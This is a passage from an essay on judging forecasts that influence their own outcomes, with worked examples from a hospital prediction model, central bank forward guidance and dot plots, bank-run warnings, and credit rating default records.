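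Records from before and after a forecast came into use are more informative. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with a good forecast. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

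Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months. Of the other half, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it.

| | Forecasts (slow, fast) | Actual survival (slow, fast) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 0.24 |
| Model decides who is treated | 60%, 40% | 60%, 20% | 0.22 |
| Model updated on the new outcomes | 60%, 20% | 60%, 20% | 0.20 |

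The score improves twice, even though the only change for the patients is that more of them died. The model also gets better at ranking them. The chance that it gave a random survivor a higher forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 71%. A calibration check would detect a problem in the second row, where 20% of patients with a forecast of 40% survive, but not in the third.

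van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the same improvement in ranking can mean opposite things. Under their assumptions, if a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good forecast, better ranking after the change means that the model did harm. If it used to treat no one, better ranking means that the model helped. The observer therefore needs a fact that the forecasts and outcomes don't contain, namely what doctors did before. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, which makes it useless for their decisions. So an observer who has both records and finds good calibration in each has some evidence that the forecasts lacked influence.

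Without an earlier record, collecting more data may not show whether forecasts affected outcomes. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of data can show this if the forecaster follows a fixed rule, such as a lender that computes each applicant's risk from their income and credit history. Two applicants with the same details always get the same forecast, so nobody sees what would have happened to such a person under a different one. A theory that attributes every default to the applicant's circumstances therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that attributes some defaults to the forecast and the higher interest rate that followed.

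Their exceptions all involve some irregularity in the forecasts. If the lender sorts people into "high risk" and "low risk", applicants just on either side of the line are nearly alike, so a jump in defaults at the line shows the effect of the label, at least on people near it. Influence can also show up if the forecast depends on people's details in a more complicated way than the outcome does, though the observer has to assume this. The most reliable irregularity is chance. An observer who knew that the newspaper was tossing a coin could tell that its forecasts were causing the runs, because nothing else could make banks with "heads" fail nine times as often as banks with "tails". Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that lenders can't do the same, because the rules they operate under don't let them set people's interest rates at random.

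## Do central bank forecasts show foresight or control?

A lender that causes defaults by predicting them does so by accident, but a central bank is supposed to influence what it forecasts. It forecasts inflation and sets a short-term interest rate, which it raises to slow price rises and lowers to encourage spending. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, aims for inflation of 2% a year. When it forecasts 2% and inflation comes in at 2%, we can't tell from the record whether the Fed predicted inflation well or controlled it well.

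### Predictions and promises

Central banks also forecast their own decisions. They tell the public where their interest rates are likely to go, which is called forward guidance. This guidance affects the economy because the cost of a mortgage or business loan depends on what lenders expect the central bank to do over the next several years.

In 2012, Campbell, Evans, Fisher and Justiniano of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago divided forward guidance into two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, predicts how the economy will develop and how the bank will probably respond. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who made his crew tie him to the mast, commits the bank to an action that it may later want to avoid. When the interest rate later matches the guidance, the bank has predicted correctly if the guidance was Delphic and kept its word if it was Odyssean.

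It is often hard to tell whether a real statement is a forecast or a promise. In August 2011 the Fed announced that economic conditions would probably warrant exceptionally low rates at least through mid-2013. Its rate stayed near zero until December 2015, so the statement was correct. But people could take it as a gloomy forecast for the economy, a reason to spend less, or as a promise of cheap borrowing, a reason to spend more. Campbell and colleagues found that when Fed announcements raised the rates markets expected, private forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts, although higher rates normally increase unemployment. This fits the Delphic reading, in which people take a higher expected rate as good news about the economy.

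The Fed's main published forecast mixes foresight and control. Four times a year, the 19 officials who attend its rate-setting committee (the FOMC) forecast growth, unemployment and inflation. Since 2012 they have also forecast the Fed's own interest rate, in a chart called the dot plot, where each dot is one unnamed official's forecast. Each official must assume "appropriate monetary policy", meaning the path of interest rates that official thinks best. An official who forecasts 2% inflation in three years' time is therefore mostly expressing confidence that good policy would achieve it. Only twelve of the 19 vote, and they may choose a different path, so an official's forecast may rest on a policy the Fed never carries out.

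### A perfect forecaster who looks like a parrot

Suppose next year's inflation is

2 + s − 0.5r + e,

where s is a shock that the bank can see coming, such as a rise in import prices, r is the number of points by which the bank raises its rate above normal, and e is a surprise that nobody can foresee. If the bank sees a shock of one point coming, it raises the rate by two points and cancels it. A bank that sees every s and sets r = 2s gets inflation of 2 + e, so its forecast is always 2%.

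Suppose foreseeable shocks to inflation have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and surprises have one of 0.5. If the bank did nothing, inflation would typically miss 2% by about 1.6 points. If the bank predicted and fully offset the foreseeable shocks, the typical miss would fall to 0.5. But a commentator who knows no economics and forecasts 2% every year would also typically miss by 0.5, because the bank keeps inflation near 2%.

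Comparing the bank with the commentator therefore can't show how much the bank knows, because both have the same error whatever it knows. If the bank could not foresee shocks and left its rate alone, both would miss by 1.6 points. The size of the error is slightly more informative, because inflation stays closer to 2% when the bank sees further ahead. But inflation also stays close to 2% when there are few shocks, and nobody observes what inflation would have been if the bank had done nothing.

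Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) found that a leading economic model forecast inflation very poorly during the calm years before the 2008 financial crisis, and that statistical methods and expert judgement did no better. They pointed out that the model implies this result, because a strong central bank removes whatever part of inflation it can predict, but that a wrong model might imply it too.

Foresight should be easier to see in short-term forecasts. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on prices, so a central bank can't offset a shock that arrives next month, and an accurate forecast for the next few months has to vary. Forecasts for later years stay close to the target. In 2021 and 2022, US inflation rose from under 2% to about 7%, yet the FOMC's median inflation forecast for the last year of its forecast period stayed between 2.0% and 2.3%. Those forecasts gave almost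 no information about inflation beyond the committee's intention to control it.

### Testing forecasts that assume a rate

One remedy is to publish a conditional forecast, which assumes a particular path for the interest rate. Some central banks have assumed that the rate stays unchanged. Others assume the path that financial markets expect. The bank in the example above could forecast 3% inflation at an unchanged rate, and observers would learn that it had seen the shock.

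A forecast that assumes an unchanged interest rate is harder to score, because the bank usually goes on to change the rate. If a bank forecasts 3% inflation at an unchanged rate, then raises the rate by one point and gets 2.4%, the raw error is 0.6 points. If the rate rise lowered inflation by 0.5 points, the forecaster's own error was only 0.1. Faust and Wright developed tests for such forecasts in 2008 and applied them to forecasts by the Fed's staff. Correcting for the rate change requires an estimate of how strongly interest rates affect inflation, and economists disagree about that number. If the effect was only 0.2 points, the same forecast was off by 0.4.

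Sometimes the interest rate roughly follows the path a forecast assumed, which makes the forecast's accuracy easier to judge. In November 2022, markets expected the Bank of England to raise its rate to a peak of about 5.25%. On that path, the Bank forecast inflation of 1.4% after two years and zero after three. If it held its rate at 3%, it forecast 2.2% and 0.8%. The Bank was telling markets that they expected too many increases, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, said so at the press conference. The Bank then raised its rate to 5.25% by August 2023 and began to cut it a year later. Inflation was about 2.5% at the end of 2024 and above 3% at the end of 2025. Energy prices and much else changed in those years, but the interest rate can't explain the three-point miss in 2025, because it broadly followed the assumed path.

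The Bank of England had by then asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. His report, in April 2024, found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened markedly since the pandemic, but that other central banks and outside forecasters of the British economy had done about as badly. He recommended that the Bank modernise its neglected software and models, drop the fan charts it used to show uncertainty, and publish alternative scenarios. He also wanted less emphasis on the central forecast, which can mislead people when the Bank doesn't believe the market path for interest rates that the forecast assumes. He left open whether the Bank should publish a forecast of its own interest rate.

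### Banks that forecast their own rate

New Zealand's central bank has published forecasts of its own policy rate since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. These forecasts are not very accurate, even though the banks set the rate themselves. Goodhart and Lim (2011) found New Zealand's forecasts excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the one after and useless beyond that. The forecasts were consistently too low while rates were rising and too high while rates were falling.

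Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has a worse record. From late 2011 it repeatedly forecast that its rate would rise but kept cutting it, until the rate reached zero in October 2014. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor for part of that time, later showed that in September 2011 traders had expected a much lower path than the Riksbank published, and that the traders were closer to the actual outcome. In February 2022 the Riksbank forecast no increase until the second half of 2024, but it raised the rate less than three months later, and by September 2023 the rate was 4%.

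The errors in the Fed's forecasts for 2022 shrank as the year went on. On current estimates, prices rose about 5.9% that year, and the Fed's rate ended the year at 4.4%.

| Forecast published | Months left in the period | Median inflation forecast | Error (points) | Median forecast of the Fed's rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 18 | 2.1% | 3.8 | 0.1% | 4.3 |
| December 2021 | 12 | 2.6% | 3.3 | 0.9% | 3.5 |
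| March 2022 | 9 | 4.3% | 1.6 | 1.9% | 2.5 |
| June 2022 | 6 | 5.2% | 0.7 | 3.4% | 1.0 |
| September 2022 | 3 | 5.4% | 0.5 | 4.4% | 0.0 |

This was an unusually bad year, so the errors are much larger than average, but the last row still fairly illustrates the effect of control. With three months to go, the officials were exactly right about the interest rate, which they were about to set, and half a point off on inflation, which they could no longer affect in time.

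The large errors higher up the table are evidence of poor foresight, but also evidence that the FOMC did not steer towards its own forecast. It could have forecast its own rate perfectly by leaving it at 0.1% for eighteen months, while inflation rose even further. It missed its forecast because it responded to an economy that it had failed to foresee.

Officials may feel some pressure to set policy to match their forecasts. American Banker's *Federal Open Market Committee meeting* describes a complaint by Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, that officials feel they must stick to their published projections even when conditions change. Mahedy (2026), a critic of Warsh's management, agrees in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* that officials were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts". An official who votes for an increase because they forecast one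 is steering the outcome toward the forecast, though probably to avoid embarrassment rather than to improve an accuracy score. The 2022 record suggests that this pressure is weak when the economy changes a lot. It may matter more in ordinary years, when the decision whether to move rates by a quarter of a point is close.

### Do markets learn about the economy from the Fed?

A Fed forecast can also affect the economy through what people infer from it. If investors believe the Fed has better information than they do, an unexpected rate rise may convince them that the economy is stronger than they had thought, and they may invest more.

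Romer and Romer argued in 2000 that the Fed's staff had considerable information about future inflation that commercial forecasters lacked. They compared commercial forecasts with the staff's, which the Fed publishes only after about five years. They also found that commercial forecasters changed their forecasts after the Fed moved its rate, which is consistent with trying to infer what the Fed knew. Nobody outside the Fed could have reacted directly to the staff forecasts, because they were secret at the time, so the comparison is some of the best evidence that a central bank had foresight. Gamber and Smith reported in 2009 that the staff's advantage had shrunk considerably since 1994, when the Fed began to announce its rate decisions.

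Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) measured changes in expected interest rates in the thirty minutes around each Fed announcement, a window so short that any jump almost certainly comes from the announcement. They found that after an upward jump, private forecasters raised their forecasts of economic growth, the opposite of what textbook economics implies. Their explanation, known as the Fed information effect, is that the announcement revealed the Fed's optimism about the economy and forecasters adopted it.

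Bauer and Swanson (2023) have a simpler explanation. The interest-rate jump is measured over half an hour, but the surveys of private forecasters come out once a month. If a strong jobs report appears between the last survey and the Fed's meeting, forecasters raise their growth forecasts. The Fed also responds to the report by raising its rate, and the increase is larger than markets expected because markets underestimated how strongly the Fed responds to good news. The rate surprise and the higher growth forecasts then occur together, although neither caused the other. Bauer and Swanson showed that economic news published before the meeting could account for the pattern, and their own survey of the forecasters also supported this explanation.

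The second explanation seems to me better supported for recent decades, partly because it doesn't require the Fed to have private information. The shrinking forecasting advantage of the Fed's staff gives little sign of such information. If the second explanation is right, Fed announcements move the economy mainly by changing what people expect the Fed to do, and seldom by teaching them anything new about the economy.

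### Reading your own words in market prices

Central banks learn from markets as well. Bond prices combine the views of many traders, each of whom may know something about the economy that the bank does not. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin pointed out that forward guidance damages this source of information, because the more closely traders follow the guidance, the more prices reflect the bank's own opinion. They call this the reflection problem.

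A simple version shows how quickly the information disappears. Suppose the interest rate that markets expect is

m = w × g + (1 − w) × t + n,

where g is the bank's guidance, t is what traders would think without it, w is the weight they give the guidance, and n is random noise in prices. A bank that knows w can work backwards to t, but its estimate is off by n/(1 − w). With noise of 0.05 points and a weight of one half, it is off by 0.1 points. With a weight of 0.9 it is off by 0.5, which is two ordinary rate changes. If traders follow the bank completely, prices contain nothing about t at all.

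Traders also have less reason to study the economy if they can do well by studying the bank. The better the bank's record, the more weight they will sensibly give its guidance, so a reputation for accuracy makes market prices less useful for correcting the bank's errors. Agreement between the bank's forecast and the market's then looks like independent confirmation, even though traders are mostly repeating the bank's forecast.

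The size of w is an empirical question, and traders evidently kept it well below one for the Riksbank in 2011. But traders can ignore a central bank's forecast of its own rate only if they think the bank will change its mind, which is easier to believe when the bank has often been wrong.

### The Fed stops guiding

Warsh told senators at his confirmation hearing in April 2026 that he didn't believe in forward guidance, as Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026) reports. On 17 June, after his first meeting as chair, the FOMC removed forward guidance from its statement. Warsh also declined to submit projections, although he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026) records his reasons, which rest on the reflection problem. He called market prices probably the most important information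 a central banker has, and complained that the Fed loses this information when markets are merely "reflecting back what we've said". Some of his colleagues objected to forward guidance in general, while others only thought it unsuitable at the time.

The dots still had a strong effect. At the press conference, a reporter told Warsh that nine officials had forecast a rate increase by the end of the year and that markets were treating this as guidance. Warsh replied that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, with big erasers. He added that each dot showed the scenario the official thought most likely, which might still have less than an even chance. That makes the dots hard to score. If an official gives one rate a 35% chance and two others less, the dot will usually be wrong even if the official is perfectly calibrated.

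The June projections have not done well so far. The median projection for the Fed's rate at the end of 2026 was 3.8%. That may not have been any official's forecast, because the 18 officials split evenly between those who expected an increase and those who did not, and the median fell halfway between two possible settings of the rate. The FOMC raised the rate in September, and in October it was 3.75% to 4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that nearly all officials expected another quarter-point increase in December, which would put the year-end rate nearly 0.4 points above the June median.

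Growth has also been stronger than the officials' median forecast of 2.2% for 2026. In October Warsh said that the economy had grown at 2.4% in the first half of the year and apparently faster still in the third quarter, so growth in the last quarter would have to fall below about 1.6% for the forecast to be right. The inflation forecast of 3.6% for 2026 will be harder to judge, because each official assumed their own preferred path for interest rates, and half of them did not want the increase that followed. Bureaucracy Times' *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (2026) makes a similar objection to Warsh's September promise to stop price rises from spreading through the economy. If price rises spread, the Fed can argue that its rate increase prevented something worse, and if they don't, it can take the credit.

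Warsh appointed a task force to review the Fed's communications. Its leaders are Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). Fraga used to head Brazil's central bank, and King the Bank of England. In June, Warsh hoped that most of his task forces would finish by the end of the year. By late October the group had announced no proposals, and Mahedy took Warsh's remarks at that time as a sign that it would not finish by year-end.

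Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it's worth. The economist Steve Ambler disagrees in *An Unwise First Step from the New Chair of the Fed*, citing a study by Norway's central bank which found that publishing its rate projections made markets less volatile and brought expectations closer to the bank's own. The study is good evidence that guidance works as control, but it does not answer Warsh, because traders who echoed the bank would produce the same results.

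A better argument for guidance is that without it, traders still have to guess how the Fed will react instead of focusing on the economy, and their guesses can distort prices as much as an announcement can. Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, argues in Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) that markets can't adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices, which may force it into larger and more disruptive moves. William English, a former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, adds that communication matters more when decisions are further apart. The Fed plans seven rate-setting meetings in 2027 and six in 2028, down from eight. Fed officials observed "bouts of volatility" in markets that autumn, but these could have come from traders thinking for themselves, from uncertainty about the Fed or from the conflict in the Middle East.

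The dispute is partly about which kind of guidance to drop. A promise about next spring's rate gives traders a number to copy. An explanation of how the Fed would respond to higher inflation or unemployment still leaves them to work out whether either will happen, so their prices would continue to carry information about the economy. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* proposes a step in this direction by publishing each official's rate path beside their forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth. Readers could then see, for example, that one official expected 2.3% inflation because they planned two rate increases, and another because they thought high inflation would pass by itself.

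The same proposal would attach names to the dots, so that people could see whose view of the economy had proved right. In June, half of the officials forecast the increase that came in September. Without names, nobody outside the Fed can tell whether those officials later voted for it, or whether they also foresaw the stronger growth. Warsh's foresight couldn't be checked even with names, because he made no forecast.

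## Can warnings of bank runs be scored when they can start the run?

A central bank can hit its own forecast by changing interest rates. Someone who warns that a bank is about to fail doesn't control the outcome that way, but depositors can make the warning come true by withdrawing their money, as they did at Merton's imaginary bank. When a run follows a warning, the forecaster may have foreseen the run, started it, or sped up a failure that would have happened anyway.

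### Why a sound bank can fail

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) works through it with 100 people who each deposit $1. The bank puts the money into loans that are worth $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank sells them after one. A quarter of the depositors will need their money after a year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two.

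This works if only 25 people withdraw early. The bank sells $32 of loans to pay them $1.28 each, the other $68 grows to $136, and each of the 75 who waited gets $1.81. If 60 people withdraw, paying them takes $76.80, the remaining $23.20 grows to $46.40, and the 40 who wait get only $1.16 each. Anyone who expects this does better to take $1.28 now, so if everyone expects it, everyone tries to withdraw and the bank runs out of money at the 79th customer. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once people expect more than about 56 withdrawals.

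Expectations of calm and of a run can both be self-fulfilling. If people expect 25 withdrawals, 25 happen, and if they expect 100, everyone withdraws, even though the bank's loans are equally good in both cases. A warning can therefore cause a run by raising everyone's expectations above 56 withdrawals at once. Diamond points out that a newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it.

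The model gives no probability for either outcome, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the bank's loans couldn't calculate the chance of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper formula supplies a probability by assuming a response curve.

### Where a weak bank tips

In 2005, Goldstein and Pauzner removed the ambiguity by assuming that each depositor sees the bank's condition with a small private error, a set-up economists call a global game. In a simplified version, a depositor who withdraws gets $1, and one who waits gets $1.10 if the bank survives and $0.70 if it fails. A bank's strength is the share of its depositors it could pay before failing.

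A depositor whose information puts the bank exactly on the borderline between calm and a run can't tell whether most other depositors are slightly more or slightly less worried than she is, so she treats every share of withdrawals from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the bank's strength is 75%, she gives it a 75% chance of surviving. Waiting is then worth 0.75 × $1.10 + 0.25 × $0.70 = $1.00, the same as withdrawing. Depositors therefore run only on banks weaker than 75%.

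A forecaster can now look for a cause of runs in advance. But a bank with a strength of 70% would have survived if its depositors had stayed calm, so evidence that runs mostly hit weak banks doesn't prove that those banks would have failed without a run.

The single threshold depends on people relying mainly on private information. A sufficiently clear public signal makes both outcomes possible again, and Morris and Shin showed in 2002 that people give public signals more weight than their accuracy justifies. In their model, each person wants both to be right and to match what others do. If a public and a private signal are equally accurate, someone who only wants to be right weights them equally. Someone who puts 80% of the emphasis on matching others gives the public signal a weight of five-sixths, because everyone else has seen it too.

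The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that more accurate public information rarely does harm in this model. It can do harm only if the public signal's error variance is more than eight times that of people's private information. A bank supervisor's information is unlikely to be that inaccurate, but a rumour could be.

### Which banks fail after a run

In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934, almost all of them before federal deposit insurance. Depositors ran on strong banks as well as weak ones. On average, a run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of runs ended in failure, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. Strong banks survived by borrowing from other banks, displaying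 cash or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

The closest thing to a test of false warnings is a group of 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. About 11% of these banks failed, or roughly six, and those that did were weak or fraudulent. Cases like the one Merton described, in which a rumour alone causes a healthy bank to fail, seem to have been rare.

Government examiners at the time agreed, attributing less than 2% of bank failures between 1863 and 1937 to runs, according to the Richmond Fed. *Bank Failures* (2026) adds that failed banks looked similarly weak beforehand whether or not they had suffered a run, and that recoveries averaged only 75% of what the banks owed. It acknowledges that this similarity doesn't show whether the banks were insolvent or weak but solvent. Low recoveries are not conclusive either, because a bank that has to sell its loans during a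 panic gets less for them.

This evidence makes it less likely that a warning can destroy a strong bank, but it makes warnings about weak banks harder to score. A forecaster can find a weak bank without much skill because the weakness shows up in published accounts, and a run on a weak bank is much more likely to end in failure than a run on a strong one.

### The names in the newspaper

The best evidence on the effects of a public signal comes from 1932. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a new government agency, was secretly lending to struggling banks. In July, Congress required the agency to report the names of new borrowers to Congress. According to Anbil and Vossmeyer's *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (2017), South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, published the names on 22 August without permission. The economist James Butkiewicz says instead that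 the Speaker of the House ordered their publication.

The first list included every bank whose loan the RFC had approved between 21 and 31 July, because the clerk had no other names. Banks with earlier loans stayed anonymous for the time being. Researchers can compare the two groups to estimate the effect of publication, because the loan date, not the clerk's opinion of the bank, decided which banks were listed.

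*Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017) found that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites an earlier version of that research, which estimated that these banks' ratio of deposits to assets fell by 5 to 7%. That is a real loss, but much smaller than a run that empties a bank. The effect on the first banks named also faded as later lists came out. An older study of Federal Reserve member banks, by Joseph Mason, found that publication had positive effects, so there is some dispute about the direction of the effect.

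Publication also changed who borrowed. In five states that Vossmeyer studied, applications from new banks fell from 3.45 a day to 0.60, although the RFC was rejecting applicants at the same rate as before. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that only weaker banks went on using the RFC, while stronger ones turned to a lender that kept their names secret. As warnings, the lists would have become more reliable over time, partly because they had frightened the stronger banks away.

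### IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank

On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer released a letter warning regulators that the mortgage lender IndyMac could fail if they did not act. Customers withdrew $1.3 billion over the next eleven business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, blamed Schumer's letter, while Schumer blamed the agency for allowing IndyMac's reckless lending.

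The size of the losses suggests that Schumer's warning was not the main cause of IndyMac's failure. Customers withdrew about 7% of the bank's deposits, but the Treasury's inspector general later estimated that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund $10.7 billion, about eight times the amount withdrawn. Even if IndyMac had sold assets at half price to cover the withdrawals, those sales would explain only a small part of the loss. The inspector general blamed the bank's risky mortgages and thought the run had mainly affected the timing of the failure.

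The shorter a warning's deadline, the more its success may be due to its own influence. A forecast that IndyMac would fail within a year would probably have come true without the letter, but a forecast of failure within three weeks might not have.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was also in trouble before the run. By the end of 2022 its unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, dates visible weaknesses at the most affected banks to 2022. In February 2023 the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart pointed out that SVB was close to insolvent at market prices. On 8 March the bank announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, and on 10 March regulators closed it.

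Congressman Patrick McHenry called the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank "the first Twitter fueled bank run". Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tested the idea across American banks in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*. They measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run, so that the run itself could not affect the measure. Banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks did. High exposure combined with ordinary weaknesses also predicted larger deposit losses that quarter. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 6.6-point loss for the most exposed third of banks, so the estimate depends on the method.

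Widespread attention on Twitter made runs worse, as Morris and Shin's model would suggest, but negative tweets did not. But exposure to Twitter was not random. Banks that people tweet about may have customers who know each other and would have spread the news by phone anyway. The researchers checked that other characteristics of the banks didn't explain the result, but they couldn't check every one.

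The depositors who ran also had good reason to. A study by staff of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), described in American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*, found that the largest uninsured depositors were the most likely to flee, while fully insured retail customers mostly stayed. Confusion over bank names moved much less money by itself. *Trademarks in Banking* (Izumi, Kotidis and Soto, 2024) found that banks sharing a name with a failed bank lost about half a percent of their transaction deposits.

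### Why supervisors keep their warnings secret

American supervisors give every bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst, and banks may not disclose their own. The FDIC keeps a "problem list" of banks rated 4 or 5, and each quarter it publishes only their number and total assets.

One reason for this secrecy is that official grades affect deposits even when the grades are unfair. After Roosevelt closed every bank in March 1933, officials let them reopen in stages. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) found that deposits grew faster at the banks that reopened first than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The stigma on the late banks lasted a decade. Official reassurance also affects depositors. The ABA Banking Journal describes a survey of about 6,000 US households after SVB failed, in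 which regulators' messages about deposit insurance made people who hadn't known about SVB much less likely to withdraw.

The FDIC keeps the names on its problem bank list secret, so depositors can't react to them and the list's misses are fairly easy to interpret. Neither IndyMac nor SVB was on the list a few months before it failed. At the end of March 2008, the listed banks had combined assets of about $26 billion, less than IndyMac alone. At the end of 2022, the total was under $50 billion, and SVB alone had more than $200 billion.

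False alarms are harder to interpret, even when the list is kept secret. Most banks on the list don't fail, but supervisors order them to raise capital or find a buyer, so some survive because they were on it. To be a sealed forecast, the list would have to be hidden from the supervisors too.

Stress tests are the main exception to secrecy. In a stress test, supervisors estimate how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published results for the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise from investors, and confidence in the banks improved. European supervisors published results in 2010 and 2011 but had no comparable common fund to supply capital. Irish banks passed in July 2010, but Ireland needed an international rescue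 that November. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and collapsed that October.

Supporters of publishing stress test results argue that it lets investors discipline weak banks and lets outsiders check the supervisors. Goldstein and Sapra argued in 2014 that investors may overreact to a published result, and that publication can make market prices less informative for supervisors, much as forward guidance does for central banks. The experience of 2009 is a good argument for publishing bad news while providing the money to fix it, but a much weaker one for publishing bad news alone. Stress tests are also hard to score as forecasts because the recession they assume usually doesn't happen.

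### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a critic publicly warns about 20 banks, giving each an 80% chance of a run within a year. The table shows what happens to them and to other banks, counting each bank once per year. The numbers are invented, but the total of 39 runs in 10,000 matches the annual rate that Correia and colleagues found for national banks.

| | Run | No run |
|---|---|---|
| Critic warned | 8 | 12 |
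| Critic did not warn | 31 | 9,949 |

Runs were about 130 times as common after a warning as without one, so the critic looks very good at finding weak banks. The critic also looks overconfident, because only 40% of the warnings came true. Two quite different critics could have produced these numbers, depending on what would have happened to the 20 banks if the warnings had stayed private.

| What would have happened without the warning | Run after the warning | No run after the warning |
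|---|---|---|
| Skilled critic: a run | 8 | 8 |
| Skilled critic: no run | 0 | 4 |
| Ignorant critic: a run | 0 | 0 |
| Ignorant critic: no run | 8 | 12 |

The skilled critic found 16 banks that were heading for a run, but in eight cases the warning led the government to guarantee deposits or the owners to put in more money. The ignorant critic picked 20 banks that were in no danger and frightened the customers of eight of them into a run. If they had kept their warnings private, the skilled critic would have had a Brier score of 0.16 and the ignorant one 0.64, but with public warnings both score 0.40.

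The US government's guarantee of deposits in March 2023 shows how hard it is to fill in the second table for real banks. Two days after closing SVB, the government promised to protect every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Deposit outflows from banks outside the 25 largest slowed within a week and stabilised the week after. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that it is unclear how deposits would have behaved without the guarantee. Anyone who forecast a wave of further runs that weekend may therefore have been wrong, or may have correctly predicted what would have happened without the guarantee.

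With enough warnings, researchers could estimate both errors by comparing warned banks with similar unwarned banks, as they did for 1932, but runs are so rare that they would need thousands of warnings. Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026) puts the historical risk of a run at nearly 1% a year for the weakest tenth of banks. If warnings doubled that risk to 2%, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level would need about 2,300 warned banks and as many similar unwarned ones. The United States has fewer than 4,500 insured banks, most of them not weak, and deposit insurance has made runs rarer than in the newspapers' heyday.

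## What does a rating agency's default record prove?

Bank runs are too rare to test warnings about them properly, but there is plenty of data on credit ratings. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The largest agency, S&P, rates about 6,800 companies. Its grades run from AAA, the best, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC down to D, for default, with plus and minus signs marking finer steps called notches. Grades of BBB- and above are called investment grade, and lower ones are called speculative grade, or junk.

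S&P Global describes a rating as an opinion about the relative likelihood of default, so its grades rank companies by risk without giving each grade a probability. To show that the order is right, the agencies group companies by grade each January and count how many default during the year. The table gives default rates from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025).

| Grade in January | Defaulted in 2024 | Average, 1981–2024 | Worst year |
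|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AA | 0% | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0% | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.17% | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 1.72% | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC and below | 28.36% | 26.12% | 49.46% |

Average default rates rise at every step below AAA, but the rate for any one grade varies widely from year to year. Of companies rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. The pattern has held since. S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that defaults fell by 19% in 2025. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) reports that no company had an investment-grade rating when it defaulted that year, though one had held such a rating a year before its default.

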